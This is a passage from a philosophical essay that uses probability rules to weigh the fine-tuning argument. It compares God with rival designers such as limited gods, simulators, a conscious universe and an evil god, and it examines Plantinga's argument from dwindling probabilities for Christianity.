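| God, before the evidence | 8% | 0.5% |
| A designer, after the evidence | 92% | 92% |
| God, after the evidence | 73% | 5% |

Both people obey the conjunction rule and Bayes' theorem. They agree that there is very probably a designer but disagree sharply about whether it is God. More evidence of the same kind won't reduce that disagreement, because it doesn't change God's share of the probability of a designer. If the evidence were also ten times as probable on theism as on the other kinds of designer, they would give God probabilities of 97% and 32%.

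### Scope and simplicity

Evidence can't set these starting probabilities, because countless theories fit the same evidence. The philosopher Richard Swinburne (2005), in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*, compares Newton's law of gravity with a law that has an extra term. The term equals zero until the galaxies reach a certain average distance from one another, which they will do tomorrow. Both laws fit every observation so far equally well. If we are right to trust Newton's law about tomorrow, it must have been more probable than the other law before any observations.

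Swinburne thinks scope and simplicity determine a hypothesis's intrinsic probability. Scope is how much the hypothesis covers and how precisely. A hypothesis with more scope has more room for error, so it is less probable. He thinks simplicity matters more. A simple hypothesis involves few things, few kinds of things, few properties and simple mathematics, and its properties are easy to observe.

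Swinburne considers theism simple because it posits a single person without limits. He holds that an unlimited amount of a property is simpler than a large limited amount, as "infinitely fast" is simpler than "300,000 kilometres a second". This preference applies to amounts of a property but not to numbers of things, so it doesn't favour infinitely many planets or gods. He concludes that theism is far more probable, before any evidence, than a universe with no explanation, and he considers weak gods and groups of gods very improbable. His argument can raise God's share of the probability that some designer exists, but it can't make theism more probable than that generic claim, just as an orbit can't be more likely to be circular than elliptical, since a circle is a kind of ellipse.

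The link between simplicity and truth is also open to question. Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, objects that theories about easily observable properties are easier to check, but that doesn't make them more likely to be true. He adds that nobody can observe God as we observe a physical object, so this part of Swinburne's standard counts against theism. In a post reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Simplicity, Theism, and Naturalism* (2014), Pruss argues in defence of theism that a God who loves beauty would make an elegant universe, so theism explains why simplicity is a guide to truth, and naturalism doesn't. That may be a point in favour of theism, but someone who relies on simplicity to make theism probable can't then use theism to justify relying on simplicity.

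### From power to goodness

If "all-powerful" entails "all-knowing" and "perfectly good", adding those two conditions does not lower the probability, just as adding "someone broke it" to "the child broke it" does not. Swinburne (2010) takes a similar approach in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*. He starts with unlimited power and perfect freedom and tries to derive the other properties.

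Swinburne argues that a person fully has a power only if nothing but the person's own will stands in the way of using it. Someone who could learn Gaelic but has never heard of the language doesn't fully have the power to speak it. So an all-powerful being must know what all its options are. To choose to start a third world war, it has to know that there have been two. To choose to make a number of planets that is prime and greater than 7, it has to know that there is such a number. Swinburne concludes that the being must know the whole past and all necessary truths, which he thinks include the basic truths of morality.

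Perfect freedom, in Swinburne's sense, means having only desires that come from reasons. He thinks that if we believe an action is good, we have some desire to do it, and that we do wrong because other desires compete with this one. A being that knows what is good and has no competing desires will therefore do the best action if there is one. Often there is no best action, and then God simply chooses, as with which way Uranus rotates, which presumably makes no difference. For this reason Swinburne's God doesn't know all his own future choices, and is all-knowing in a more limited sense than many believers expect.

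The derivation is ingenious, but I think the other properties can still lower theism's starting probability. The knowledge follows only because Swinburne defines unlimited power to include awareness of every option. A being that could do anything it thought of, but didn't think of everything, is all-powerful in a more ordinary sense. The goodness follows only if there are objective moral truths and knowing them is enough to motivate someone. Poston replies that such principles are necessary truths if they are true at all, so they add nothing to theism's content. That is correct, but someone who is only 60% sure of a principle can be at most 60% sure that a derivation relying on it succeeds.

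Theism is poorly described as three independent conditions. If unlimited power makes unlimited knowledge fairly probable, and the two together make goodness fairly probable, then the probability of all three may not be much lower than that of unlimited power alone.

### Light, gravity and the photon

The first factor is the hard one because it depends on whether unlimited power is simpler than limited power. Swinburne argues that it is, mainly by citing cases from the history of science. The philosopher M. C. Bradley examines these cases one by one in *The Fine-Tuning Argument: The Bayesian Version* (2002).

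According to Swinburne, people in the Middle Ages preferred an infinite speed of light to a large finite one that fitted the observations equally well. Bradley answers that Alhazen, whose work was the main medieval source on optics, thought that light takes time to travel. Followers of Aristotle did think light spreads instantly, but probably because it looks that way. In a dialogue by Galileo, the Aristotelian character argues that it does because we see the flash of distant artillery at once but hear the sound later.

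Swinburne claims that Newtonian scientists took gravity to act instantly. But Pierre-Simon Laplace, the leading Newtonian after Newton, concluded only that gravity was either instantaneous or much faster than light. Later physicists did treat it as instantaneous, but that also makes the calculations easier, which is not evidence that it is true. Physicists give the photon zero mass because special relativity would be inconsistent with any other value, not because zero is a neat number.

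Bradley's criticism leaves Swinburne without a clear historical case. Miller's earlier paper, *Is theism a simple hypothesis?* (2015), offers some replacements, such as the unlimited range of gravity and the belief, almost universal until the twentieth century, that the universe had always existed. The physicist Walther Nernst thought that denying the universe's infinite age betrayed the foundations of science. But Miller admits that it isn't clear whether people believed the universe had always existed because that was simpler.

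Swinburne also argues that a limit "cries out for an explanation" and the absence of a limit does not. If a designer could make a universe of this mass and no heavier, we would want to know why. Bradley replies that we can equally ask why there should be a being with unlimited power. He also warns that a theory about a simple being (one without parts) isn't necessarily a simple theory (one with few assumptions).

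Poston thinks there is a real difference between having limits and having none, since physicists look for a deeper reason why a constant has one particular value. I find this plausible for a designer with some exact amount of power. But "a designer with limited power" doesn't specify an amount, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the exact versions.

### One unlimited designer and many limited ones

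Wynn (1993) objects in *Some Reflections on Richard Swinburne's Argument from Design* that there is only one way to have every power but endlessly many ways to be limited. Even if an unlimited designer is more probable than any single limited one, it may be much less probable than all of them together. For example, if it is a thousand times as probable as each of a million limited designers, it has about 0.1% of the designers' combined probability.

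Bradley reaches a similar result by arguing that traditional theism is no simpler than a vast number of other versions of theism. Each version would then get an equal share of the probability, and evidence that they all predict equally well would leave each with almost none.

Miller replies by comparing the law that all protons have the same charge with the claim that exactly one proton in the universe has a different charge. Our observations fit both, because we would almost certainly never have come across the odd proton. But the second claim has as many versions as there are protons, roughly 10^80 in the observable universe. If each version were even a billionth as probable as the law, all of them together would be 10^71 times as probable, and we should be practically certain that there is an odd proton somewhere. Since nobody believes this, the law without exceptions must have a higher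 intrinsic probability than all its rivals put together, and counting rivals is a bad way to measure probability. Miller thinks the same holds for a God who can do everything, compared with gods who can do everything except scratch their left ear or their nose.

This is the best argument for a large share, and it does refute the step from "there are many versions" to "they are more probable together". It is less clear that it helps against ordinary limited designers. A person who can lift 50 kilograms isn't a being of unlimited strength with an exception for everything heavier. We also expect protons to be alike partly because experience has taught us that particles of one kind are alike. Every agent we know, however, has uneven powers. People can swim but can't fly, for example. If we exclude our experience of agents because intrinsic probability comes before all evidence, we should exclude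 our experience of particles too.

Miller also replies to Wynn that limited and unlimited designers aren't always rivals, because an unlimited God might have created a limited being that set up the universe. This is true, but it doesn't much help a believer who wants to say that God designed the universe directly.

Spreading the probability evenly over the possible amounts of power doesn't settle God's starting probability either, because the result depends on the scale used to measure power, as it did with the cosmological constant. Swinburne has suggested thinking of God as having zero limits, which puts God at the simple end of the scale. But Miller concedes that power seems a more natural thing to measure than lack of power.

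### Modesty and coherence

Draper thinks simplicity is the wrong standard for setting a hypothesis's starting probability. In *Simplicity and Natural Theology* (2016), he argues that whatever is right about simplicity follows from a more basic standard, coherence. Secular Frontier's *Potential Objections to Swinburne's Cosmological Argument* (2014) describes his full view, that only modesty and coherence determine the starting probability.

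A hypothesis is modest if it claims little, and coherent to the extent that its parts support one another. Modesty is the idea behind the conjunction rule. By the product rule, an added claim makes a hypothesis less modest but lowers its probability only a little if the rest strongly supports that claim. Philosophers often compare "all emeralds are green" with "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue afterwards". Both specify a colour for every emerald at every time, so they are equally modest. But today's green emeralds lead us to expect green ones later, not blue ones, so the first hypothesis is more coherent.

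This explains better than a list of simple properties why some details about a designer lower the probability only slightly. Adding "all-knowing" to "all-powerful" lowers it little, because it is hard to use unlimited power without knowledge. Adding "wants exactly 10^80 neutrons" to either would lower it a lot. Draper accepts that theism's unlimited properties make it uniform and so fairly coherent.

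Draper thinks theism starts out improbable because it isn't modest. He compares two very general views: that the physical world came first and produced minds, and that something mental came first and produced the physical world. They seem to mirror each other, so neither should start above 50%. Theism is one specific version of the second, with a single mind that is personal, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. Its starting probability must therefore be below 50%, and Draper thinks it is much lower.

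Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) illustrates the argument with the wave and particle theories of light. Light shining past a round object leaves a bright spot in the middle of the shadow, which the wave theory easily explains. A defender of the particle theory can add assumptions until it predicts the spot too, but the patched theory is less modest and less coherent than the original. In this comparison, theism is a patched version of the more general belief in something supernatural, a belief that doesn't naturally lead to a God with unlimited properties.

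Poston replies that the alternatives within the second view are much worse. Two finite minds that jointly made the world would have limits with no explanation, so theism gets "the lion's share" of the probability. He thinks only three theories of everything are serious candidates: theism, a form of atheism in which every possibility is real in some world, and axiarchism, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. Each would start at about a third. God is the only designer on this list, so God gets nearly 100% of the probability of the generic claim that there is a designer. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much an unexplained limit should lower a theory's probability. Poston thinks it rules a theory out almost completely, but the mystery of a limit seems a weak reason to put the theory's probability near zero.

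Draper has a more precise argument for a ceiling on theism's probability. Aesthetic deism posits a God just like the God of theism, except that this God is motivated by beauty instead of moral goodness. Draper thinks the two views are equally probable before any evidence and that aesthetic deism explains evil slightly better. If they can't both be true, theism must end up below 50%. Since both views posit a designer, theism could also account for at most half of the probability that a designer exists, so the figure of 80% would be too high.

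As Miller points out, this requires the two views to exclude each other, which is questionable. Swinburne could also deny that they start out equally probable. If his derivation works, a being who knows all the reasons and has no competing desires will care about suffering as well as beauty, so a God who cares only about beauty would be the stranger hypothesis.

### Must a designer be as complex as its design?

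Richard Dawkins, the biologist and author of *The God Delusion*, has an objection that applies to every designer. He argues that it doesn't help to explain something complex, like a brain, with something at least as complex. A mind able to design a universe would have to be extraordinarily complex, so it would be at least as improbable as what it was supposed to explain.

Miller gives three replies to Dawkins. The first is that much of a brain's complexity is physical, and God has no physical parts. The second is that a complex God wouldn't make theism a complex theory, since the complexity of a thing is different from the complexity of a theory about it. The third is that unlimited properties can be simpler than large limited ones. The second reply is the strongest, because a short theory can have very complicated consequences, as Newton's laws do. However, Dawkins's worry is about the starting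 point itself. A being who knows everything has a belief about every fact, and that looks like a great deal of content.

Swinburne answers that having a belief isn't like storing an object inside oneself, and he compares God's knowledge to taking in a scene at a glance. I doubt that this settles the question, because we need a complicated brain to take in a scene. Miller himself allows that a mind may need many parts, and that much depends on whether "person" can be a basic kind of thing, not made up of anything more basic.

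All the minds we know of depend on complicated bodies. This is a good reason to doubt that minds exist without bodies, but it is evidence, so it isn't part of intrinsic probability. A sceptic can use it later in the calculation, but only once. The complexity objection mostly lowers the probability of a designer of any kind. It would reduce God's share of that probability only if a mind that knows everything must be more complex than one that knows just enough to make a universe.

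Dawkins also can't conclude that a naturalistic explanation is better just because God is improbable, since the alternative may be improbable too. Logan Paul Gage, a philosopher who defends theism, adds that the success of science hasn't confirmed atheism, because science has also revealed new puzzles.

### Uncertainty about the method

Most people who have followed these arguments will be unsure which method is right, and this uncertainty affects God's share. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to Swinburne's approach, on which God's share would be 80%, and a 90% probability to an equal division among so many designers that God's share would be practically zero. The average of the two shares, weighted by these probabilities, is about 8%.

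Bradley calls the probability of traditional theism "nugatory", meaning too small to matter. To agree with him, a person would have to be almost certain that Swinburne's, Miller's and Poston's arguments all fail, not just find Swinburne's unconvincing. Theists have a similar problem, since someone who is 90% confident that theism's share is 80%, and puts the other 10% on an equal division of the probability, can't go above about 72%.

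If God's share of the starting probability of a designer is 8%, the evidence in the table would raise the probability of a designer to 92% but the probability of God to only about 7%. If the evidence were also ten times as probable on theism as on the other designer hypotheses, the probability of God would be 44%.

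## Rival designers: limited gods, simulators and a conscious universe

The probability that a designer exists is divided between God and other possible designers. Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) contains the best-known list of these alternatives. In it, Cleanthes compares the world to a machine and infers that its maker has a mind like ours, only greater. Philo replies that anyone who relies on this comparison should accept all of it. A dull carpenter can build a fine ship by copying what others learned through centuries of mistakes, so there may have been many botched worlds before this one. People build ships and cities together, so several gods may have made the world. Human makers grow old and die, so the god may be dead and the world may have carried on alone. Or our world may be "the first rude essay of some infant Deity", who abandoned it in embarrassment.

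"An apprentice god made the world" and "a perfect God made the world" are rival claims, so the conjunction rule doesn't rank them. To compare them, we need their priors and likelihoods. If an orderly world is about equally probable under both, observing order barely changes their relative odds.

"A god made the world" doesn't specify whether the god still exists. Philo adds that the god has died, and most believers add that the god is alive, so both claims contain an extra condition. The constants of physics would be the same either way, so fine-tuning can't help decide between them.

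Two modern defenders of the committee, Raphael Lataster and Herman Philipse, argue that if there is any god, there are probably many. PhilPeople lists a 2017 reply to them, *The problem of invoking infinite polytheisms*. There is one way to have exactly one god and infinitely many ways to have several, but infinitely many possibilities can't have equal shares of the probability, any more than an unlimited range of constants can. The shares have to shrink eventually. If each extra god halves the probability, a single god has 50% of the total. If each extra god lowers it by only a tenth, a single god has 10%. Whether there are probably many gods therefore depends on how much each extra god lowers the probability, not on how many possibilities there are.

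Modern rivals to theism are more detailed than Philo's. Donahue compares four of them with theism in *Of simulations and conscious universes*, which PhilPeople listed in 2026 as forthcoming in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy. He thinks the usual fine-tuning argument proves too little because it compares theism only with chance or a multiverse. Similarly, a prosecutor who shows that murder by the defendant is more likely than suicide hasn't ruled out an accident or another killer.

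### A creator who could do no better

Goff defends a God of limited power in his part of the 2025 review by Lewis and colleagues. Removing the values of the constants from the equations of physics leaves a mathematical structure. Goff proposes that God could make only universes with that structure and couldn't interfere with one after making it. On his view, God wanted intelligent life, and the only way to get it was to choose suitable constants and wait for evolution. God would have taken a less painful way if there had been one.

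God's purpose then explains the constants, and God's limited power explains the suffering. In *Beyond God and atheism*, a post for Oxford University Press, Goff gives the example of a shrew that paralyses its prey and eats it alive over several days. Some theists reply that a world without suffering would have no courage or compassion. Goff answers that a doctor may not kill one healthy patient for the organs that would save five others, and that a creator has no right to kill people with hurricanes so that others can be brave. Donahue thinks the doctor's case doesn't settle this. He argues that killing one innocent person would not be wrong if it were the only way to save the whole human species, so whether such a killing is wrong depends on what is at stake.

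Goff admits that his hypothesis may be slightly more complex than theism, but the difference may be larger than that. His God can get the energy of empty space right to about one part in 10^120 but can't divert a hurricane. A limited creator could have had many other combinations of abilities, and only some of them would account for both the constants and the suffering. By the product rule,

P(limited God with these limits) = P(limited God) × P(these limits | limited God).

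If the last factor is 1 in 100, specifying the limits makes the hypothesis's prior probability 100 times lower. Goff could avoid this reduction by leaving them out, but a God with unspecified limits might have been too weak to choose the constants or strong enough to stop the hurricanes. The evidence would therefore be less probable on this hypothesis, as it was for a designer with unspecified aims.

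### A universe that chose its own constants

Goff also suggests that this God is the universe itself, an idea he worked out in 2019. He started from a gap in physics, which describes what matter does, for example that a mass attracts other masses and resists a push, but not what matter is apart from its effects. Some philosophers think the answer is consciousness, the one thing we know directly. In Goff's version, the universe is one conscious mind, and everything in it, including us, is part of that mind.

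A conscious universe need not be able to think, so Goff adds that it can recognise and act on what is valuable, and can foresee the results of every choice open to it. It needs foresight because it chose the constants billions of years before anything was alive. He places the choice in the first 10^-43 of a second, a period that current physics can't describe, and regards the laws of physics as limits on what the universe can do.

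In favour of this view, Goff points out that it only gives more properties to the universe, which we already believe in, whereas theism adds a being of a completely different kind. He concedes that attributing foresight to the universe counts against the view. It counts against it less than an unrelated detail would, since a mind that acts for reasons would probably foresee some of the results.

Donahue's objections concern conditions that don't support one another in this way. On Goff's account, the constants had no settled values at first and acquired them later. Donahue compares this to a theory of gravity that matches Einstein's except that gravity's strength changes sign in 2100. Nobody takes such a theory seriously, although it fits every observation so far.

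He also asks why the universe allowed the Holocaust. The laws of physics didn't make it inevitable, so a universe that can choose among physically possible events could have prevented it. Goff's later condition that God can't interfere after creation would answer this, but it implies that the universe was free for a tiny fraction of a second and has been powerless for almost 14 billion years since. Restricting its power to the constants doesn't work either, because life also required special initial conditions, such as low entropy (roughly, little disorder). The universe must therefore have controlled how matter was arranged at the start and lost that control immediately afterwards.

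*Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* raises a different objection, that a universe able to tune itself must already have precise features that make the tuning possible, and Goff's hypothesis doesn't explain those features. The objection is fair, but it isn't specific to a conscious universe. It resembles Dawkins's complaint about God, and a theist who answers Dawkins by treating God's mind as a simple starting point has to explain why Goff can't do the same with the universe's mind.

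### Programmers

A designer could also be a programmer running a computer simulation that contains us. The philosopher David Chalmers says that even a naturalist could believe in a god of this kind, since the programmer would have set the simulation's constants without being supernatural. Mizrahi, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2017), concludes that even if fine-tuning shows that there is a designer, it is weak evidence for a supernatural one.

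Mizrahi thinks that simulators are also a better explanation than God, because they would be people like us with more advanced computers rather than a new kind of being. He adds that the hypothesis is testable, because a simulated world might be made of something like pixels, which would put an upper limit on the energy of particles. Physicists do find such a limit in cosmic rays, but it is poor evidence for a simulation because we should expect it either way. They predicted it in 1966 from collisions between cosmic rays and the radiation left over from the early universe.

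The usual reason for taking simulators seriously is an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He holds that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run simulations of people, almost no civilisations that could run many such simulations do so, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Bostrom doesn't strongly favour any of the three. Harris supports the second in *The simulation argument reconsidered*. If it is true, most of the reason to think that we are simulated disappears.

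Donahue raises a dilemma about the simulators' own world. If its physics is like ours, it is fine-tuned too. The simulation would then explain why our universe permits life but not why theirs does.

By the conjunction rule, "someone in an undesigned world simulated our universe" can't be more probable than "an undesigned world contains intelligent life", because the first entails the second. If Barnes is right that an undesigned world with physics like ours has a probability of only 10^-136 of permitting life, simulators who live in such a world can't have a higher prior probability than that. They can't explain fine-tuning better than luck does, because they require the same luck. Supposing that the simulators were themselves simulated only repeats the problem in another world.

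Donahue argues that the simulation hypothesis loses most of its support if the simulators' world instead has different physics and doesn't need fine-tuning. We expect simulations because we may be able to run them ourselves one day, and this is evidence about worlds with our physics. Chalmers expects simulators to be interested in life. This is plausible of human beings, but nobody knows what would interest creatures from a completely different kind of world. Such creatures would also probably copy their own physics, which they know can support observers, rather than invent a new one. If they did invent one, they would need to simulate it in enough detail that we never notice a fault, which no video game comes close to doing. Barnes's failure to find any laws that permit life without fine-tuning also counts against a simulators' world that doesn't need it.

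We can illustrate the combined effect of these requirements with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an undesigned world makes life easy, and that each of three further conditions (an interest in life, a new physics and sufficient detail) has a probability of 1 in 100 given the earlier ones. The whole hypothesis then has a prior probability of 10^-8. That is low but far higher than 10^-136, so a person who has already ruled out God and a multiverse might prefer simulators to luck. *Simulations all the way up!* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that if even a weak version of the simulation argument works, fine-tuning should move atheists towards believing that we live in a simulation.

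But the 1% chance that life arises easily also helps the atheist who doesn't believe in simulators. A 1% doubt about Barnes's calculation raised the probability of life without a designer to about 0.001, 100,000 times higher than 10^-8. Simulators explain life much better than luck does only if Barnes's figure is almost certainly right, and in that case a world where the simulators could easily have arisen is almost certainly impossible.

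### An evil god

The remaining rival is an evil god, with the same power and knowledge as God but the opposite character. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Stephen Law challenged theists to explain why a perfectly good god is much more reasonable to believe in than a perfectly evil one. He restates the challenge in an interview, *The Evil-god Challenge* (2024). Most people reject the evil god because the world has too much love, beauty and kindness in it. Law asks why the world's suffering isn't an equally good reason to reject the good one.

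Believers in a good god can say that he allows cruelty because people couldn't freely choose to be kind without being free to be cruel. Someone who believes in an evil god can reply that he allows kindness because people couldn't freely choose to be cruel without it. If suffering gives us the chance to be brave, happiness gives us something to lose. Collins (2019), in *The evil-god challenge*, presses this point by asking why the theist's answers are any better than their mirror images. (This is John M. Collins, a different philosopher from Robin Collins.)

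Fine-tuning doesn't help to decide between a good god and an evil one, because an evil god who wants victims needs living creatures as much as a good god does. If the mixture of good and bad in the world is also about equally probable on both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the choice between them depends on the priors.

Some classical theists try to make the priors unequal by arguing that evil is only the absence of good, as darkness is the absence of light. A completely evil god would then be impossible, because he would consist of an absence. The Catholic website Strange Notions defends this view and quotes Law's reply that we could just as well call good the absence of evil.

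Goff's reason is better. He thinks a designer who sees what is valuable and has no other impulses will act on it, so an evil god would need some flaw to explain his motives. Like Swinburne's derivation of goodness, this relies on the principle that seeing what is good is enough to motivate an agent. If someone is 60% confident in the principle, rules out the evil god if it is true, and treats the two gods as equally probable if it is false, the good god gets 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. This clearly favors the good god, but the evil god's 20% is still too large to ignore.

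Law assumes that the good in the world makes belief in an evil god unreasonable. *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) argues that this "problem of good" fails, and that Law has therefore given no reason to think belief in either god is unreasonable. This reply to Law may succeed, but if the good in the world doesn't count against the evil god, he keeps whatever probability he started with, and that probability isn't available to the good god. A theist who uses this reply still needs a reason, such as Goff's, to give the evil god a low prior.

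Near the end of Hume's book, Philo considers four hypotheses about the causes of the world. They may be perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of opposing good and malicious forces, or neither good nor malicious. He thinks the world's mixture of good and bad counts against the first two, and the steadiness of the laws of nature counts against the third, so he finds the fourth by far the most probable. This hypothesis fits the suffering well, but a designer who is indifferent to our welfare may also care little whether we exist, so it gives us less reason to expect fine-tuning.

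### What theists add to explain suffering

Donahue complains that Goff rescues the conscious universe by adding one condition after another. Theists seem to do something similar when they say that God has a good reason to allow suffering. If a perfectly good God would never allow so much suffering without a good reason, then

P(suffering | theism) = P(reason | theism) × P(suffering | theism and reason).

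Suppose the probability that such a reason exists, given theism, is 10%, and that with the reason, this much suffering is 50% probable. The suffering is then 5% probable given theism. If it is 50% probable given Goff's limited God, it favours that God over theism's God by 10 to 1. We can set all other evidence aside and suppose one of the two exists.

| Prior odds, theism to limited God | Posterior odds | Posterior probability of theism |
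|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 20 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

If Goff is right that his hypothesis is only slightly more complex than theism, the first row is closest to the truth. If Miller and Poston are right about how improbable arbitrary limits are, one of the lower rows is. The result also depends on the 10% probability of a reason. At 50%, the suffering would favour the limited God by only 2 to 1.

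The theist's addition differs somewhat from Goff's. If a perfectly good God exists and allows the suffering we observe, God must have a reason, so saying that there is one adds no further condition. The low likelihood of that suffering given such a God already counts against the theist's view. Naming the reason does add a condition, so "God allows suffering so that people can be brave" can't be more probable than "God allows suffering for some reason", however much more satisfying it sounds. Theists therefore do best to leave the reason unspecified unless they have separate evidence for a particular one.

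Donahue defends theism by citing Kirk Durston, who argues that every event has consequences that spread through history, so we can't tell whether any particular evil is pointless. According to PhilPeople, Donahue thinks sceptical theism undercuts the fine-tuning argument, except for Durston's version, which he thinks supports it. But Goff can use Durston's argument too. If we can't tell what would have happened without the Holocaust, we can't tell whether a good universe would have prevented it. The argument answers Donahue's objection to a conscious universe just as well as it answers Goff's objection to God, so the comparison between the two depends on their priors.

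Donahue mostly leaves suffering out of the evidence because it threatens every argument for God equally, and he wants to know what fine-tuning alone supports. This is a reasonable way to judge one argument, but anyone who wants to know which designer is most probable has to count suffering too.

### Four rivals at 15 percent

Two of the four hypotheses that Donahue compares with theism are the simulation and the conscious universe. The other two have no designer. Axiarchists think the universe exists because its existence is good. Donahue objects that goodness is an abstraction and can't cause anything, and that if nothing causes the universe to exist, its goodness doesn't explain why it exists. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has suggested that laws of nature may direct the universe towards life. Donahue replies that such laws could have pointed towards anything, so they have the same problem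 as the demon with a favourite sequence.

He concludes that none of the four explains fine-tuning better than theism and, less confidently, that theism explains it better than each of them. But he warns that theism can be better than each rival without being probable. If each of the four rivals has a posterior probability of 15%, together they have 60%. Theism could then have at most 40%, which is more than twice the probability of any single rival but still makes theism more likely false than true. Similarly, in the vase example, the visitor's most probable story about how it broke was probably false.

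Donahue thinks the rivals' combined probability will stay below 50% if each is improbable enough, and that his arguments make this plausible. Four rivals would have to average less than 12.5% each. He also admits that he hasn't examined limited gods separately and that the true explanation may be one nobody has thought of.

His figures would still make a designer probable, because the simulators and the conscious universe are both designers, and adding their 30% to theism's 40% gives a 70% probability that someone designed our universe. A person could reasonably believe in a designer on these figures without believing in God, simulators or a conscious universe in particular. The figures also give no probability to an undesigned universe that permits life by luck, a multiverse, an evil god or Philo's committee, so any probability we give to these has to come from the hypotheses he includes.

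## From a designer to the God of one religion

Someone who believes that an all-powerful and good God set up the universe, rather than a simulator or a limited god, could still be a Jew, a Christian, a Muslim or none of these. Each religion adds claims about what God has done in history and what God wants from people. The existence of a designer also does not imply such a God. In *The Argument from Miracles*, the philosopher Daniel Bonevac points out that a designer of the universe need not be its creator, just as an architect need not be a builder, and that neither role entails perfect goodness or unlimited power.

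"Christianity is true" entails "God exists", so by the conjunction rule it can't be more probable. The best-known attempt to work out how much less probable it is comes from the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he argues that historical evidence can't make Christianity probable enough to believe. He thinks Christians can instead know that their religion is true through the work of the Holy Spirit.

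### Plantinga's chain

Plantinga reduces Christianity to four claims: human beings need salvation, Jesus was God in human form, his suffering and death atoned for our sins, and salvation is open to everyone. He then imagines someone who tries to establish these claims from what nearly everybody accepts, treating the Bible like any other ancient book. The argument has six steps, and Plantinga gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

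| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far, lowest values | Product so far, middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| God would reveal something to humankind | 0.9 to 1 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the four claims | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.567 | 0.684 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.340 | 0.479 |
| By raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 | 0.306 | 0.431 |
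| The extension to the four claims is true | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.214 | 0.345 |

Plantinga rounds the final products to 0.21 and 0.35. He considers his values generous, and expects that "many will howl with indignation" at the 0.9 for God's existence. The fifth step is uncertain because God might have raised Jesus to reward a holy life, or to support the Pharisees' belief in the resurrection of the dead against the Sadducees, who rejected it. For the sixth, Plantinga supposes that Jesus founded a church and that God has kept it from error. One then has to show that this church teaches the four claims, and today's churches disagree about them. He admits that exact numbers for such matters are ludicrous, and uses them only to see what our vague estimates imply when combined.

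Plantinga calls the steady loss of probability the "principle of dwindling probabilities". He criticizes people who show that one step is probable, add it to what they know, and then mistakenly treat it as certain when they take the next step.

### A floor of 0.21

On these figures, the product is the lowest possible probability of Christianity, because the four claims might be true even if one of the steps is false. Swinburne, whose earlier book *Revelation* was Plantinga's model for the argument, gives an example in *Response to Plantinga’s Argument from “Dwindling Probabilities”*. God might have endorsed what the church taught even if it wasn't a sensible extension of what Jesus taught. The full probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways the four claims could be true. It can't exceed 0.9, because the four claims can't be true unless God exists. Plantinga's figures therefore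 allow any probability from 0.21 to 0.9.

Swinburne adds that a long argument need not be a weak one. Suppose someone picks 90 of 100 widgets at random and finds that they are all red. It is then reasonable to think that all 100 are red with a probability of about 0.9. This conclusion also depends on a chain of steps, one for each of the ten remaining widgets, and each step must have a probability of about 0.99 given the earlier ones. In Plantinga's chain, most of the drop in probability comes from the three steps about what Jesus taught, whether he rose, and whether the later extension of his teachings is true. Without those three, the product is 0.73 even with the lowest values.

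Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, answers that even a probability of 0.9 would not be enough for belief. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, a sensible person believes that rain is very likely, but doesn't believe that it will rain. Plantinga also thinks that people can know things that are improbable on the evidence everyone shares. The evidence against a man may include a motive, a criminal record and a credible witness who says she saw him at the scene, but he knows he is innocent because he remembers hiking alone miles away.

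The example works because the suspect's memory is evidence that no one else has. If the Holy Spirit does give Christians knowledge, they are in a similar position. But members of other religions can be equally sure because of their own experience, and an outsider can't tell from anyone's confidence who is right.

### Before and after new evidence

Timothy and Lydia McGrew think that Plantinga confuses the probability of God's existence before we consider the evidence for the resurrection with its probability afterwards. In *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), which shares its title with Bonevac's paper, they agree that Christianity can't be more probable than God's existence on the same evidence. But the earlier probability of God's existence does not limit the later probability of Christianity. Evidence that God raised Jesus is also evidence that there is a God, so it raises both.

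For example, suppose someone starts by giving God's existence a probability of 20% and "God raised Jesus from the dead" a probability of 1%. She then learns of testimony that is 1,000 times as probable if God raised Jesus as it is if God exists but did not raise him, or if there is no God.

| Claim | Before the testimony | After the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 20% | 93% |
| God raised Jesus | 1% | 91% |
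| God exists but did not raise Jesus | 19% | 2% |
| There is no God | 80% | 7% |

As in the example of the ball among the pieces of the vase, the conjunction rule holds within each column, but the specific claim's later probability of 91% is far higher than the general claim's earlier probability of 20%.

Plantinga defended his argument in 2006 with the example of an agnostic who gives God's existence a probability of 0.5. Even if the resurrection is practically certain given that God exists, the agnostic can't give it a probability much above 0.5, because it is practically impossible if God doesn't exist. The McGrews reply that this is true only if the 0.5 is based on all the evidence, including the evidence for the resurrection. An agnostic who settled on 0.5 before looking at that evidence has to revise it.

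William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, also thinks that Plantinga wrongly held the evidence fixed while adding claims. According to Craig's answer to a reader in Reasonable Faith's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, Plantinga accepted this analysis and said he was objecting only to the way Swinburne had first formulated his argument. Swinburne replies that he had always brought in new historical evidence at each stage, although he hadn't set out the probabilities.

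The McGrews are right about the mathematics, but their reply only removes a limit on how probable the resurrection can be. The figure of 1,000 in the example was invented. If the testimony were 10 times as probable with the resurrection as without it, the probability that God raised Jesus would rise from 1% to about 9%.

### An email from Croatia

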